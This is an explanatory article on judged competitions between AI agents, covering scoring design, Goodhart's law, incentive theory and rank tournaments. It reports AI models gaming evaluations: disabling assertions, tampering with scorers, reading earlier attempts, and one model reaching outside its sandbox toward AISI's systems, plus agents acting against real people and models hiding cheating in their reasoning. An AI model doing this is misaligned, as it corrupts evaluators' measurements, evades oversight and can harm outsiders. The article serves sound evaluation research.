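# Judged, harmless competitions between AI agents, and how their scoring is gamed

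## What a judged contest between AI agents consists of

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by taking an action, such as making a move or running a command, reading the result and choosing the next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Researchers, companies and governments compare agents by having them compete in board and video games, simulated fights, hacking contests on closed networks, debates before a judge, or sets of scored tasks called benchmarks. Agents in a benchmark never meet, much like students sitting an exam, but the benchmark serves as a contest once somebody lists their scores side by side.

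The organisers want the ranking to reflect an ability that matters outside the contest, and they want the contest to harm nobody outside it. Agents have undermined both aims by scoring points in ways the organisers never meant to reward, some of which involve acting outside the contest.

### The parts of a contest

In a software repair contest, for example, the organisers give every competitor the same bug report and the same copy of a real program's code. The bug might be an assertion (a line that halts the program when some condition does not hold) that fails in certain cases because keys and values in the program's data overlap. The fix suggested in the report might be to remove the duplicates. The competitors, called *entrants*, may be agents straight from their developers or programs that teams have built around somebody else's model.

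Entrants act in an *arena*: a game, a simulator, a closed network or, here, a folder of code on a computer that the organisers control. The folder normally sits inside a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an entrant's actions from reaching anything outside it. Every attempt should start from a clean copy of the folder. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which the company's Claude models gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier attempts.

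The *scope* lists the systems an entrant may touch and the actions it may take. In the repair contest, an entrant may edit and run the program but may not download a later version in which the maintainers have already fixed the bug. The scope often differs from the sandbox, which limits what an entrant is able to do. An entrant with an internet connection can download the later version even though the scope forbids it.

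The *harness* is the software that runs a model, gives it tools and passes its output on for scoring. A score always depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic's guide reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found faults in the tasks and the scoring, including a check that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

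The *scorer* turns an entrant's conduct or output into points. In software repair it is usually a set of tests, small programs that run the repaired code and compare the results with the correct ones. Passing the tests is a *proxy*, something measurable that organisers score in place of the quality they care about. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that in such a case the evaluator means "fix the issue", while the scorer checks only whether the code passes its tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives other proxies in daily use, such as user ratings in place of helpful conversation and benchmark scores in place of competence.

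One way to narrow the gap is a *held-out test*, which entrants and their developers cannot see before scoring. If a visible test checks that the program returns 49 when given 7, an entrant can pass it by writing code that returns 49 for 7 and does nothing useful for any other number. That code would fail a held-out test with different numbers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that applies the same idea to whole benchmarks by scoring models on blind data.

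The method used to turn points into a ranking can decide who wins. Agents vary from run to run, so organisers usually allow several attempts at each task. If an entrant succeeds on a given task with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. Anthropic's guide calls these pass@k and pass^k. One entrant might have a 50% chance of repairing any bug on each attempt, while another always repairs the same half of the bugs and never the rest. Both average 50% on a single attempt. Over three attempts, the first scores 87.5% if one success is enough and 12.5% if all three must succeed, while the second scores 50% either way.

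NIST's guidance on benchmark statistics, as ExecutiveGov summarises it, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The difference matters for rankings because an entrant that leads by one bug on a list of fifty may well not lead on the next fifty. When entrants compete head to head, organisers collect *pairwise comparisons*, which are verdicts on which of two entrants won or which of two entries is better. From these they estimate each entrant's *rating*, a number used to predict who will beat whom.

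The last component is the prize, which goes to people. A developer gets a place on a leaderboard, a customer or sometimes money, while the model itself usually gets nothing. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reports that models tampered with scoring code in METR's own evaluations although no reward depended on the score. METR attributes this to a habit carried over from training, which had rewarded such conduct in similar tasks. If that is right, removing the prize will not stop the behaviour. The human testers who tried METR's tasks had a financial stake in their scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did, though a few used simpler means such as starting the clock late.

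### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest way to score a contest is by the rules of the game. In chess, checkmate decides the winner, so nobody needs to assess how well either side played. Checkmate is what winning at chess means, and it becomes a proxy only when organisers use it to infer something wider, such as skill at planning. Scoring is less straightforward in many video games, because they count points as well as victories. Rogero recounts the case of a simulated boat that circled to collect bonus items and never completed its race.

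An *automatic scorer* is a fixed program outside the game, such as the tests in the repair contest. A repair must usually make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before, which is the standard Anthropic's guide describes for one popular benchmark. These programs are fast, cheap to run and consistent, but they also reject good work in an unexpected form, as the "96.12" case showed.

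A human judge can recognise good work in many forms, but is slow and expensive, and sees only what the organisers show them. Rogero gives the example of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead hovered between the ball and the observer's viewpoint, so the observer thought it had grasped the ball.

An *AI judge* is a language model that grades an entry or chooses between two. It might grade whether a customer-service agent showed empathy in a conversation with an angry customer, a quality that no fixed program checks well. The same judge may grade the same conversation differently a second time, so organisers need to compare its grades with those of human experts. Anthropic recommends fixed programs where they are sufficient, AI judges where the task needs flexibility, and people mainly to check the other two. Many contests combine these methods.

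### How organisers keep a contest harmless

The safest contests have effects only inside a simulation, where a fighter can lose every bout without anyone getting hurt. Their scoring can still be exploited, because any simulator has bugs and an entrant may find them before the organisers do. In another of Rogero's cases, a virtual body that was supposed to learn to walk used a simulator fault to slide along the ground. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes this from the boat problem, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. The boat's designers had rewarded the wrong thing and needed to change the points, whereas a buggy simulator needs repairs or tighter constraints. If entrants can write and run code, they can also reach the machine that runs the simulation, so even a simulated contest may need a sandbox.

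In hacking contests, organisers put real programs with real weaknesses on a closed network and let entrants attack them, often to find a "flag", a secret string that proves the break-in. Damage to the target doesn't matter. The risk is that an entrant will break out of the network or into the organisers' own machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one failure in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. One of its hacking tasks was misconfigured and had no solution. The model under test kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage and no leak, but adds that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

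Closing the network completely prevents entrants from using it for legitimate purposes, such as installing software packages or looking up documentation as a human specialist would. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run fully offline, while hacking tests allow package installation and a short list of approved sites. Each approved site leaves some room for cheating, so somebody has to judge whether it is useful enough to justify that risk.

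Other contests involve real people or real money within set limits. An agent might trade with a small capped sum, or negotiate with volunteers who have agreed to take part. The people it deals with are exposed to its mistakes, and resetting the arena does not recall a message or a payment. In October 2026 three US agencies, including NIST, published advice on incidents in the training and testing of agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies list unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions among the risks. They recommend giving agents the least access they need, sending their traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed addresses, and having a quick way to stop them. They also advise organisers to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently.

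A contest can fall into this last category without anyone intending it. AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access in a hacking evaluation in July 2026, and its *Incident Report* says that some of them took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### What counts as gaming

*Gaming* means gaining points without doing better at what the organisers meant to measure, whether or not the entrant breaks a written rule. When the entrant is a trained AI system, researchers mostly call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

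The repair contest shows why the definition needs care. One entrant follows the bug report and adds code that removes the overlapping keys and values, as the organisers intended. Suppose a second entrant corrects the earlier function that causes the overlap, so the duplicates never arise. The organisers had not thought of this solution, but it is legitimate because the bug is gone and the program works. A scorer that compared the edited lines with the official repair would wrongly fail it. A third entrant turns the assertion into a comment, which the computer ignores. The program no longer halts and the tests pass, but the overlap is still there. CAISI found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, did this.

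A fourth entrant downloads the maintainers' later version and copies their repair. Its submission may match the intended solution exactly. Anthropic's guide advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because designers cannot foresee every valid path. That advice works for the second entrant but not for the fourth, whose only fault is how it got the repair. To catch the copying, someone has to read the record of what the entrant did.

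Evaluators have used three tests to sort such cases. AISI's test is whether the entrant broke a written rule. It counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the rules, without assuming an intent to deceive. Under this test, the fourth entrant cheated, but the third did not if the rules let entrants edit the program freely and don't mention assertions. The second test is whether the entrant knew that its conduct was unwanted. This can't be determined from the third entrant's submission alone, because the entrant may have mistaken the assertion for the fault. The last test is whether the conduct defeated the evaluator's intent, and both the third and fourth entrants fail it.

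CAISI chose intent. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up its work in 2025, define cheating as exploiting the gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have built it, so that the measurement loses its validity. The argument for this choice is in NIST's *Background*, an accompanying page. An evaluation exists to predict performance elsewhere. If an entrant scored by switching off an assertion, its score says little about how it will repair other software, and this holds whether the entrant was cunning, confused or within the rules. Fairness between entrants points the same way, since a loophole that counts penalises those that did the task as intended. (The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), says that it has stopped publishing its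 research.)

A case from METR supports CAISI's choice. In one task, models were allowed to use only a small set of operations from a programming library. Many used forbidden ones, and the scorer often missed this and gave them very high scores. METR set the task aside as ambiguous because it could not tell whether the models had broken the restriction as a learned strategy or had forgotten it. This distinction doesn't matter for a ranking, because the high scores were wrong either way.

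The weakness of the intent test is that organisers who see a surprising solution can always decide afterwards that they had not intended it. METR notes that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often takes specialist knowledge. Written rules protect entrants from judgments made in hindsight. CAISI advises organisers to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others, and then to enforce them, since an unenforced rule only handicaps those who obey it. Its own earlier instructions for a hacking benchmark were too strict in one respect and too lax in another. They barred entrants from looking up any additional information about a weakness, although human researchers routinely inspect the source code. They also never said that entrants had to use that weakness, so an entrant could crash the server with a flood of data and collect the points. The new wording lets entrants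 look up information and rules out that kind of crash.

Whether an agent stayed within its rules and scope is also the right test for harm. The model that tried to reach AISI's systems from outside had clearly left its scope, even though it gained no points and so did not distort any ranking.

Whether a system knows it is gaming a task matters when deciding whether to trust it with real work. The program that steered the circling boat had no concept of a race. A language model that can explain why a shortcut is unwanted, and takes it anyway, is more worrying. METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether one of its plans for gaming a task adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But in AISI's later experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

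## The theory of scoring rules

Organisers see an entrant's score, but not how the entrant divides its effort between doing the task and gaming the scorer. They hope that the easiest way to raise the score is to do the task well. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this is true for simplified cases.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each of which needs a different fix.

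*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is the sum of ability and luck, selecting the highest scores also selects good luck. Suppose entrants' true success rates average 50%, and ability and luck follow bell curves of the same width. An entrant that scores 64% then has an expected true rate of 57%, because half of its lead over the average is expected to be luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this as the easiest variant to beat, since one can correct for the expected luck. But shrinking every score toward the average by the same fraction doesn't change the ranking, so an organiser who wants a more reliable one needs more tasks or more attempts.

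The harm from the noise depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top scores. A game with no cap on points can produce such errors. For example, the boat that circled for bonus items could in principle outscore an honest racer by any margin.

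*Extremal* Goodhart arises when competition pushes entrants outside the range in which the proxy worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. In a simulated walking race, speed may be a fair guide to walking ability among ordinary entrants, while the fastest slide along the ground because of a fault in the simulated physics. Checking the proxy on average entrants would not reveal this, so organisers need to look closely at the winners.

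*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not improve the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a scorer trained on past answers may learn to reward length. A debater can then gain points by padding its speeches without arguing any better. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtler case, in which a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests were correlated partly because some pupils were better at taking tests, so the training is likely to weaken the correlation. A developer that drills a model on one benchmark's question format may likewise make that benchmark a poorer guide to how the model does on other work, even if the model gets no worse.

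*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A contest that awarded a point for every bug fixed would give entrants a reason to add bugs first. Such a competitor can deliberately cause any of the other three failures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak for adversarial strategies, but expected that this could change. METR's 2025 report of models tampering with scoring code suggests that models have since become capable of such strategies.

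### Rewarding only part of the work

Even an accurate measure can do damage if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of teaching the basic skills on the test.

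In the model, an employer pays a worker according to measured results, and the worker divides effort between tasks. Take two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each. The worker's cost of extra effort on a task rises with effort already spent on it, at rates *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂. It may also rise with effort spent on the other task, at rate *C*₁₂, for instance because both tasks use the same working day. The best reward per unit of measured performance is then

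α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. The denominator reduces the reward when the measure is noisy. The numerator reduces it when the tasks compete. In software repair, the first task might be passing the tests and the second writing code that the next programmer can understand. If readable code is worth twice as much and *C*₁₂ is half of *C*₂₂, the numerator is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. The employer should then pay nothing for passing tests, although passing tests is valuable and the measure may be perfect. If the two tasks instead make each other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward should go up.

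Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose work is worthless without care and courtesy, which nobody can measure. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's attention away from both, so the best contract pays a flat fee. This result depends on the assumption that people do some work without incentives and are willing to divide their effort among tasks as the client prefers.

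A contest can't copy the flat fee, because giving everyone the same score would produce no ranking. Two of their other results apply better to contests. An employer can encourage an unmeasured task by restricting what else workers can do, which supports a narrow scope and a tight sandbox when output is hard to judge. They also find that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A contest might similarly score speed in one event and have people review code quality in another.

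*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a preprint, applies the multitask model to AI systems. It starts from five axioms, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some dimensions of quality, and derives that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the dimensions left out. Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a similar conclusion. The preprint also claims that the share of dimensions evaluated falls towards zero as agents get more tools, because the number of dimensions grows with the number of tool combinations, while evaluation grows much more slowly. This seems too pessimistic for tasks with a checkable end result, since a single test of whether a repaired program runs correctly can cover many combinations of tools.

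### When points can induce honest work

In the teaching example, some of the valuable work does not affect the score. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies the case in which both honest work and gaming raise the score.

In the model, an entrant divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only *features*, such as an exam mark, and not how the effort was divided. Effort *x*ⱼ on action *j* contributes to feature *i* at a rate αⱼᵢ, so the feature is *F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ), where *f*ᵢ is increasing, with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score. The rule must be *monotone*, meaning that better features never lower the score and there is always some feature whose improvement would raise it.

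In their main example, a teacher grades an exam and homework. Studying improves both marks, cheating improves only the exam mark, and copying answers improves only the homework mark. Suppose each hour of study adds 2 points to both marks, while each hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one. If the grade depends on the exam alone, students do best by cheating. If the grade is the sum of the two marks, an hour of study adds 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3, so students do best by studying.

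The result changes if an hour of study contributes only 1 unit to each mark. A student can replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise them. No choice of weights prevents this, and neither does a more elaborate monotone rule, because better marks always earn at least as good a grade under such a rule.

The general condition for inducing a single action uses the same substitution. It depends on the least effort, on any mix of actions, that would match every feature produced by an hour of the desired action. If that is less than an hour, no monotone rule can induce the desired action. Otherwise, some rule makes it optimal to put the whole budget into that action. In the classroom, the test is to divide study's contribution to each mark by that of the corresponding form of cheating, then add the two ratios.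 The sum must be at least 1, so the first case passes (2/3 + 2/3) and the second fails (1/3 + 1/3).

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever some monotone rule induces the desired work, a linear rule, meaning a weighted sum of the features, does too. If a monotone rule succeeds, entrants have no substitute that takes less effort, or they would have used it. Finding the substitute that takes the least effort is a linear programming problem. The solution to its companion problem, called the dual, gives a weight for each feature. When no substitute takes less effort than the desired action, the evaluator can choose weights under which no other action adds more to the score per hour. Because returns to effort never increase, if no small shift of effort raises the score, no large shift does either. The theorem also covers desired mixes of several actions.

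A more complicated formula therefore can't fix a contest in which gaming produces the same features with less effort. The organisers have to change what they observe. In the failing classroom case, a third assessment of the same kind would bring the sum of the ratios to exactly 1, which is just enough. In software repair, a held-out test adds a feature that honest repair improves and hard-coded answers don't.

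Kleinberg and Raghavan are sceptical of keeping the rule itself secret. Details tend to leak through the decisions it produces, and until they do, insiders have an advantage. This objection applies less to held-out tests because organisers can publish the scoring rule and hide only the questions, although questions can also leak.

### Detection and penalties

Organisers can also make gaming less rewarding by catching it. Suppose an hour of real work earns 6 points, an hour of gaming earns 9, and organisers detect a gamed hour with probability *q*. If detection only cancels the gamed points, an hour of gaming earns 9(1 − *q*) points on average, which is less than real work earns only when *q* is above 1/3.

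If organisers let the gamed points stand but deduct a penalty *P* for each detected hour, gaming earns 9 − *qP* on average, and real work scores higher only if *qP* is more than 3. The detection rate *q* must therefore exceed 30% for a 10-point penalty, but only 5% for a 60-point penalty. If organisers also cancel the gamed points, *q* must exceed 3/(9 + *P*), which is about 16% for a 10-point penalty.

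False alarms limit how far large penalties can make up for poor detection. If organisers wrongly penalise honest hours with probability *f*, the condition for a penalty alone to deter gaming becomes (*q* − *f*)*P* > 3. With a detector that flags 5% of gamed hours and 5% of honest ones, no penalty is large enough. Disqualification takes away whatever an entrant has already earned, so it deters the leader much more than an entrant that has earned nothing. All of these calculations assume that entrants care about their average points, which may not be true when only the top of the table gets a prize.

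*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, includes an appendix that models training on test data as a game in which contamination has costs and can be detected. Each developer chooses a level of contamination from 0 to 1 and benefits in proportion to how far its level exceeds the others' average. It incurs a fixed cost for contaminating at all and a further cost that rises with the level, and detection is certain if it trains only on the benchmark. The others' choices change a developer's total payoff but not its best level. If every level above 0 costs more than it gains, nobody contaminates. Otherwise, all developers choose the same level and none gains an advantage, so the ranking is preserved but the scores no longer measure what they appear to measure. This outcome depends on every developer having the same costs and the same benefit from contamination.

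### Whether a proxy can rule out hacking

Detection would be unnecessary if the proxy could not be exploited. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows when such a proxy can exist. A *policy* is a complete description of how an agent acts in every situation. A proxy is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true reward.

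The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' values can also be unhackable or hackable. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than to cleaning the kitchen alone.

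If an agent chooses from a finite list of distinct policies, such as the robot's eight choices of rooms, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that does not copy the true reward. If policies can vary continuously, for example because training can slightly raise or lower the probability of each action, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward order policies differently, their weights point in different directions, and some small change of policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The same is true even among policies that already score close to the maximum.

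The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It assumes nothing about how the arena responds to actions. The continuous case seems to apply to current entrants, since language models normally choose their words by probabilities. If so, almost every practical scorer would be hackable.

However, real entrants search only part of the space of strategies. The theorem proves that a harmful exchange exists, but training might never find it, and it might lower the true reward only slightly. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts strategies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to come across while pursuing the proxy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very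 unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work ignore small reversals or weight each one by the chance of encountering it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition makes positive guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts essentially the same definition and proves that, under its theorem's assumptions, its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this sense.

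The looser definition suits a developer deciding whether optimisation has made a system worse than the one it replaced. It is less useful for ranking entrants, because one that honestly repairs 60% of bugs and fakes another 20% may be much better than the base policy and still beat a rival that honestly repairs 70%. The objection about limited search also weakens as entrants get better at searching.

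### Benchmarks as games between designers and developers

Recent theory treats benchmark designers and AI labs as players who respond to each other. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a designer who sets the weight of each test item and a lab that then decides how to spend on training. For a single item, the best weight is *wx*/(*x* + *rs*), where *w* is the social value of better performance, *x* is how readily investment improves performance, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the lab's aversion to risk. When *x* equals *rs*, the best weight is half of *w*. An important item may therefore deserve a low weight if labs can hardly improve on it or if its results are very noisy.

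Haupt and colleagues estimated stand-ins for these quantities on a common set of question-answering benchmarks, using small models and a survey of which tasks workers want AI to automate or assist with. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve about half the items, while pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14%. They conclude that weighting all items equally would steer labs towards whatever fine-tuning can improve.

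Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model competing developers who divide investment between capabilities such as mathematics and coding to win more head-to-head comparisons. Developers with similar strengths can end up building similar models, while those with different strengths can specialize. In one example, two developers are each four times as productive as the other in one field, and each invests only in the field where it is stronger. But shared scoring weights can also pull quite different developers towards the same profile.

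Both models assume that points reflect real capability. In Haupt and colleagues' version, society values benchmark performance itself, so a lab that memorised the answers would count as doing some good. These models can explain why developers neglect some abilities, but not why they fake others.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) does include gaming. In its model, a firm can invest in genuine quality, in tricks specific to the benchmark, or in influence over how the benchmark weights its parts. The return on influence rises with the stakes and with how open the designers are to private pressure. The detection arithmetic above does not cover influence, since a firm that has shaped the rules in its favour can then compete honestly under them.

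*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first. It treats datasets as voters and models as candidates, so training on a dataset is like bribing a voter. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of datasets that would work. This gives organisers only limited protection, because a cheat can train on more datasets than necessary.

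### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume the organiser knows more than real organisers do. Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator knows every available action and how much it contributes to each feature, and they leave relaxing the second assumption to future work. In practice, organisers often learn of a form of gaming only when an entrant uses it. The payoffs also change as models improve. A more capable model may earn more than 6 points from an hour of real work, but it may also find an exploit worth 20, so a detection rate that deters gaming this year can fail next year.

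*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that formal games become intractable as the players become more varied, know different things and influence each other through more channels, so it uses simulations in which language models play the various organisations. In these simulations, private held-out benchmarks did not always narrow the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction. Since the players were language models, this result is better read as a reason to doubt that private benchmarks reliably narrow the gap than as a measurement of how real developers behave.

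The effort models also treat a developer and its model as a single player trying to score points. If models game tasks out of habit, as METR suggests, a leaderboard penalty changes their behavior only if the developer trains them differently in response.

The score doesn't include harm to outsiders. In these theoretical models, an entrant has no reason to leave its scope when that earns nothing, yet the AI model in AISI's misconfigured task did so. Reducing the reward for gaming would not have prevented this, because the AI model was still trying to complete the task.

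## The theory of ranking competitors

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student's grade depends only on that student's own marks. Most contests instead reward entrants for outranking others. An entrant can then gain by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising its own, and it may do better with a gamble than with a strategy that scores higher on average.

### Prizes for rank

Economists first analysed rewards based on rank in the workplace. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Lazear and Rosen noted that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although the person's ability does not. They explained the raise as a prize that makes all the vice-presidents work harder.

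In their model, each of two workers produces an output equal to effort plus luck. The one with the higher output receives *W*₁ and the other *W*₂. When the two are evenly matched, each adds effort until

(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g* = *C*′

where *C*′ is the cost of one more unit of effort and *g* is how much that unit raises the chance of winning. Suppose the difference in luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10 points. One more point of output then raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, so with a $1,000 gap between the prizes it is worth $50. If luck varies twice as widely, the same point is worth only $25, and the employer has to double the gap to get the same effort.

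Lazear and Rosen show that, for workers who don't mind risk, the right gap between the winner's and loser's prizes produces the same effort as paying for each unit of output. Ranking is also more practical because the employer needs to know only who did better. Anything that affects everyone equally cancels out, so an unusually hard set of bugs in a software repair contest would lower every score without changing the order.

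If only the top places win prizes, entrants gain from taking risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, an essay by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, compares two strategies. One reliably earns 90 points and finishes between tenth and twentieth. The other has a 10% chance of earning 100 points and coming first, and otherwise earns nothing and comes last. The second strategy averages 10 points, but only it has a chance of winning the prize.

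### Sabotage and spite

In the two-worker model, taking a point from the rival raises a worker's chance of winning exactly as much as producing one more point. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) concludes that where workers can harm each other, a firm should narrow the gap between prizes, even though this weakens the incentive to work. Chen's *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003) adds that the most able competitors attract the most sabotage, so the best one may not win. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm tested for sabotage by having people do clerical work and assess one another's output. When a prize depended on rank, people marked their rivals down, and they worked less because they expected to be marked down too. The same problem can arise in a contest where entrants grade each other.

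An entrant can gain from sabotaging a rival even when doing so lowers its own score. Suppose two entrants have 50 points each, and one can do something that lowers its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. This would make the score 49 to 47, a combined loss of 4 points. The saboteur would lose money if the organisers pay for points. But if they pay for rank, its 2-point lead would help it, raising its chance of winning from 50% to 60% with the luck assumed above.

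This matters less in a large field, because a randomly chosen victim is unlikely to be an entrant's main rival for the prize. But Oesterheld notes that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their meetings become effectively zero-sum, meaning that whatever one loses the other gains.

His remedy is to divide the entrants at random into groups A and B. Everyone in A plays everyone in B, but the organisers rank each group separately, so no entrant plays anyone it is ranked against. In the example above, the entrant would be giving up a point to hurt an opponent whose score has no effect on its own rank.

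The split reduces the information that the contest produces, because with 40 entrants, each one meets 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders can also undo the split by ranking all the entrants together. They can run the full tournament if the organisers publish the programs, or compare the two groups if the organisers publish the scores. Entrants who care about that unofficial ranking have a reason to be spiteful again. Publishing only the order within each group would make the comparison harder, but it would hide how close the runner-up came and might encourage more gambling. The proposal is also of little use in chess, where playing well means harming the opponent's position.

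It also would not restrain an entrant that wants to harm others for its own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton reserve the word "spite" for this case, a preference for frustrating other people's preferences as an end in itself. Language models may also respond to competition more strongly than the prize justifies. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that models debating under competitive pressure developed harmful adversarial behaviours, which it calls "over-competition".

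### The prisoner's dilemma tournaments

The best-known tournaments between programs used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides can gain. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection.

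Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. His first tournament had 14 entries and a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the highest total score won. The second tournament drew 62 entries from people who had seen the first results, and the last round was no longer known in advance. Anatol Rapoport's "tit for tat" won both tournaments. Runestone Academy's *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments* describes it as cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever its opponent did in the round before.

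Tit for tat can't beat any opponent in an individual match. It defects only after its opponent has done so, so at best it draws, and at worst it finishes 5 points behind. It won under Axelrod's scoring, which counted total points, because it cooperated profitably with so many opponents. Suppose two copies of tit for tat and one program that always defects each play the other two for 200 rounds. The copies earn 600 points each from their match together, and the defector beats each of them by 204 to 199. The defector would come first if matches won were counted, but it comes last on total points, with 408 against 799 for each copy.

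Researchers reran the tournament in 2004 and again in 2005. The organisers added noise, so that players sometimes made the opposite move to the one they had chosen, and explicitly invited researchers to submit more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton won by submitting programs that helped each other, using a method described in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007).

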